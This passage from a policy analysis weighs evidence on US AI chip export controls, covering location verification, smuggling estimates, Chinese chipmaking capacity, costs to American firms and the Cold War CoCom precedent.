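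### Conditional controls and location verification

Some researchers want to avoid this choice by changing the chips. Under a conditional control, the limits on a chip depend on its built-in safeguards. Tao Burga of IFP gives an example in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keep the limit at 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified as secure. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop safeguards. The Diffusion Rule is gone, but BIS could attach similar conditions to other licences.

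Location verification is the safeguard closest to being ready for use. In the version Burga describes, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China.

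CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* collects critics' objections, including that smugglers could fool the location-verification system with proxies or artificial delays. But a delay can only make a chip seem farther from the server, so it cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. A smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine near the server reply in its place. Burga thinks that only a state-backed group with physical access could do this, and that doing it for thousands of chips would be very costly. Because China could sponsor such a group, he would not rely on these safeguards to sell chips there.

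It is harder to tell whether a chip has been smuggled when it does not respond. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, but some legitimate data centres have no internet connection, and large cloud companies leave some of their chips switched off. The Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits in such cases, but these would again require inspectors.

Cost seems to be a minor obstacle. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and the network of servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year, while designing an advanced AI chip costs more than $500 million. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives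 privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

The commercial objection is more serious. Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company, and rivals could advertise chips without the feature. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, although Nvidia denied that the chip had any. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to give the government access to encrypted communications, which helped foreign companies sell alternatives on privacy grounds. A location check reveals much less than an encryption key, but buyers may not trust that the chip reports only its location.

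The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign document, presents location verification as a way to export more chips without more smuggling. That could work for countries such as Malaysia, where Mittelsteadt's objection to broad controls is also strongest. But location verification would not make his catch-all control any easier to enforce, because a chip's location is the same whoever uses it. As CSIS notes, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

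### How soon decisive AI might arrive

Much of the disagreement is about when AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies will arrive. ICLE sets out two scenarios. If such AI arrives within two or three years, China will have to respond with the chips it has, and a temporary shortage could be decisive. If it is ten or more years away, China may have built its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends the controls on the assumption of the first scenario, while Thompson doubts them on the assumption of the second.

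In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* applied this reasoning to the H200. It argued that the strictest controls made sense only if AI far beyond human ability was close, but that progress had "hit a wall", with only modest gains on some benchmarks.

Later results contradict the claim of a plateau. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. The best score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3%. That same month, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had also beaten the earlier trend on an index combining many benchmarks. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis,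 a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Rapid progress makes each chip more valuable, as City Journal argued, because the chips that run chatbots today could soon run agents that do scientific research. But it is still unclear when decisive capabilities will arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's results.

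It is also unclear how much of this progress came from chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Algorithms can spread to China in ways that chips cannot, which supports Mittelsteadt's case. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits RAND's point about experiments. Anthropic has a stake in the question, since its chief executive campaigns for the controls.

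Mittelsteadt bases his view of timing on adoption, which he expects to be slow, as it was with electricity. Excellent models in 2026 would be consistent with this view, because a factory may still take years to reorganise around them. The comparison with electricity is much weaker for cyberattacks, because a small team with a strong model and enough chips could do serious damage without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

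## The evidence on smuggling, Chinese chipmaking and costs to US firms

Mittelsteadt called smuggling easy but never estimated its scale. Grunewald and Fist (2025) made an early attempt in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Some of their evidence came from Chinese sellers' advertisements, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

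### How many chips smugglers moved

The research group Epoch AI made a more detailed estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026), concluding with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch estimated the same flow at both ends. At the export end, it added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been diverted. The alleged total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of it from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

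That last step accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch's median assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but Epoch allows for rates from 10% to 80%. If all 282,000 chips had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 smuggled chips in total, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million.

Epoch's resale model multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which it usually put between about 200 and 12,000. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from its export-side model. The two results are close but not independent, because some cases appear in both and the resale model takes some of its ranges from CNAS. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 also started from CNAS's figures, so the published estimates agree partly because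 they share inputs.

Customs records are a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the suspicious trade for 2026 at $11 billion or more in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers.

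These records cannot show whether the shipments contained restricted chips, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade rarely match anyway. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. Nanos and his co-authors also say that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, but this figure rests partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells.

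The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest known smuggling scheme. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed that it would use them itself. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors give a firm figure for only some of these shipments, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors, and that two conspirators used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels.

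One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another 2026 case, an alleged attempt to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand.

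Border seizures seem small compared with the purchases in the Super Micro case. Malaysia intercepted a shipment of AI servers in October 2026 that the sender had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment was worth about half a percent of those purchases.

The Super Micro case raises problems for both broad and narrow controls. The scheme ran for about two years under broad controls. But it depended on a false statement about who would use the servers, and a narrow control would also rely on statements about end users.

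### The chips that never arrived

Even if smugglers supplied a third of China's compute, we would still not know what share of the chips China wanted got past the export controls. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises that to about 1.9 million, out of roughly 22 million worldwide.

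Any estimate of how much compute China would have had without the controls is a guess. One starting point is China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which was about a fifth in the financial year to January 2023, the year the controls began. If China had also had a fifth of the world's compute, it would have had 4.4 million H100-equivalents, 3.2 million more than it made or bought legally. Smuggling would then have filled about a fifth of that gap at Epoch's median estimate, a tenth at the low end of its range and half at the high end. China might have bought less than a fifth, in which case smuggling filled a larger share of the gap.

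The price of smuggled chips also suggests they are scarce. Epoch notes that resellers in China can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for servers, which buyers would not pay if they could easily get the servers elsewhere.

IFP made a similar comparison for chips added in 2026. It estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China that year. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. The first figure is too high, given the evidence of smuggling, but legal sales could supply far more chips than smugglers have.

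Mittelsteadt was therefore right that many chips reach China despite the controls. But the evidence does not support his stronger claim that the controls bring little benefit, because most of the chips China would probably have bought without them seem never to have arrived.

### Rented chips

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which was generally legal before November 2026. According to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Even a perfect ban on shipments would have left much of that supply unaffected.

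The November rule has already disrupted this business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Lenders have reportedly frozen finance for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and some owners are trying to sell their Nvidia hardware.

The rule may also slow Chinese developers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, puts their lag behind the American frontier before November at three to six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

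That forecast came within weeks of the rule. American developers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the chip rule.

### How close China is to making its own

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each one is much weaker. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI gives these median estimates for 2026. The last row follows from the first two.

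| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average compute per chip (H100-equivalents) | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has six to seven times the computing power, so it produces about 26 times as much compute. McGuire assumed higher Huawei production, two million chips in 2026, and reached a similar result, with Huawei producing 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

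Because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, they have to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. The best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

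High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. About a third of the chips Huawei makes this year will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and half will use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

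Even the processors in some of Huawei's chips came from abroad. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes illicit production at TSMC that gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s. This was a serious failure of enforcement, but it also means Huawei's recent output overstates what China can make by itself.

The H100-equivalent is an imperfect measure because it counts only arithmetic speed. Huawei's best chip this year does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but its memory is comparably fast, and memory speed often matters more when developers run finished models. Huawei also connects many more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which could make up for some of the individual chips' weakness. But its software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with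 Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

### What the controls did to Chinese investment

Beijing had already set targets for domestic chips by 2015, so the controls cannot have started its drive for self-sufficiency. The money raised by its main chip investment fund is a rough indicator of whether they sped it up. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The large increase after the 2022 controls fits Mittelsteadt's account, but the 2019 round was already nearly 50% larger than the first. The 2019 round is also an imperfect baseline, because it came months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List.

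The effect on Chinese demand is easier to see. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang has an interest in blaming the controls, but the same report describes Huawei overtaking Nvidia in China. By the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips instead.

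More customers could also help Huawei improve. Epoch points out that when Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Nvidia built much of its advantage by working with demanding customers like this. Huawei is at an early stage of this process, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

Mittelsteadt has a point that the controls push Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers. But China is still far from self-sufficient in AI chips, in large part because of the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory. The evidence therefore favors the advocates of broad controls, at least until 2030.

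### What the controls cost American companies

The clearest figures on costs to US firms concern the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. After the US government began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. It also reported being unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million on its own chip for China and expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue over the year.

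Nvidia was growing so fast that these large sums soon stopped showing in its results. The $10.5 billion of lost sales was about a tenth of what it would otherwise have sold in those two quarters. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it sold almost no H20s and still had record revenue of $57 billion.

A shortage of chips helps to explain this. When Nvidia cannot meet demand, it can sell the chips it does not sell in China to other customers, or use the memory and factory capacity to make other chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will use about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and says that Nvidia is cutting the memory in next year's flagship chip because of short supplies and rising prices. The H20 was a partial exception, since Nvidia had designed it for China and had to write off much of its stock. If the shortage ends, losing Chinese sales will cost more.

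Mittelsteadt's larger worry was that the controls would leave companies with less to spend on research. Nvidia's research and development spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, while the controls were in force. It might have spent more with full access to China, but a lack of money has not caused it to fall behind.

Weaker chips also brought in more revenue relative to their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $18,000 for the servers in the Super Micro case. Part of the difference reflects the H20's fast memory, which isn't counted in H100-equivalents. Still, a limit that allows weaker chips can preserve a lot of revenue for each unit of computing power China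 gains, which is an argument for well-chosen thresholds rather than a total ban.

Other American suppliers may find it harder to replace Chinese customers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) studied American companies after the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, a loss of $130 billion in value. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers had made up the loss with new customers elsewhere.

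This study is the best support for Mittelsteadt's claim about costs, but it covers restrictions on named Chinese companies, which are narrow controls. Most of the cases also date from before the AI boom, and suppliers then had no queue of other buyers. The study gives good reason to think that export controls hurt the companies they affect, but much less reason to think that narrow controls avoid this harm.

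American companies do not seem to have lost the wider AI market to Chinese rivals so far. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. For AI chips, the evidence favours advocates of the controls, because American firms have had losses, but these are small compared with Nvidia's growth. The halt to shipments in Southeast Asia could change this if it lasts, since it affects the third countries where Mittelsteadt most wants American technology to spread.

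### The Cold War precedent

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a panel of the US National Academies estimated that national security export controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985, about 0.2% of GDP, and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs. The panel recommended shorter control lists and closer coordination with allies, much as Mittelsteadt does.

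CoCom's export controls leaked too. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet engineers also copied IBM's computers for two decades. Yet the Soviet computer industry stayed years behind, so controls can leak for decades without the target catching up.

CoCom's contribution to that is hard to determine, because central planning would have held back Soviet computing anyway. China is also a much stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was. It has large private technology companies that need millions of AI chips, and Huawei can improve its products by selling to them, whereas Soviet computer makers had no comparable commercial market.
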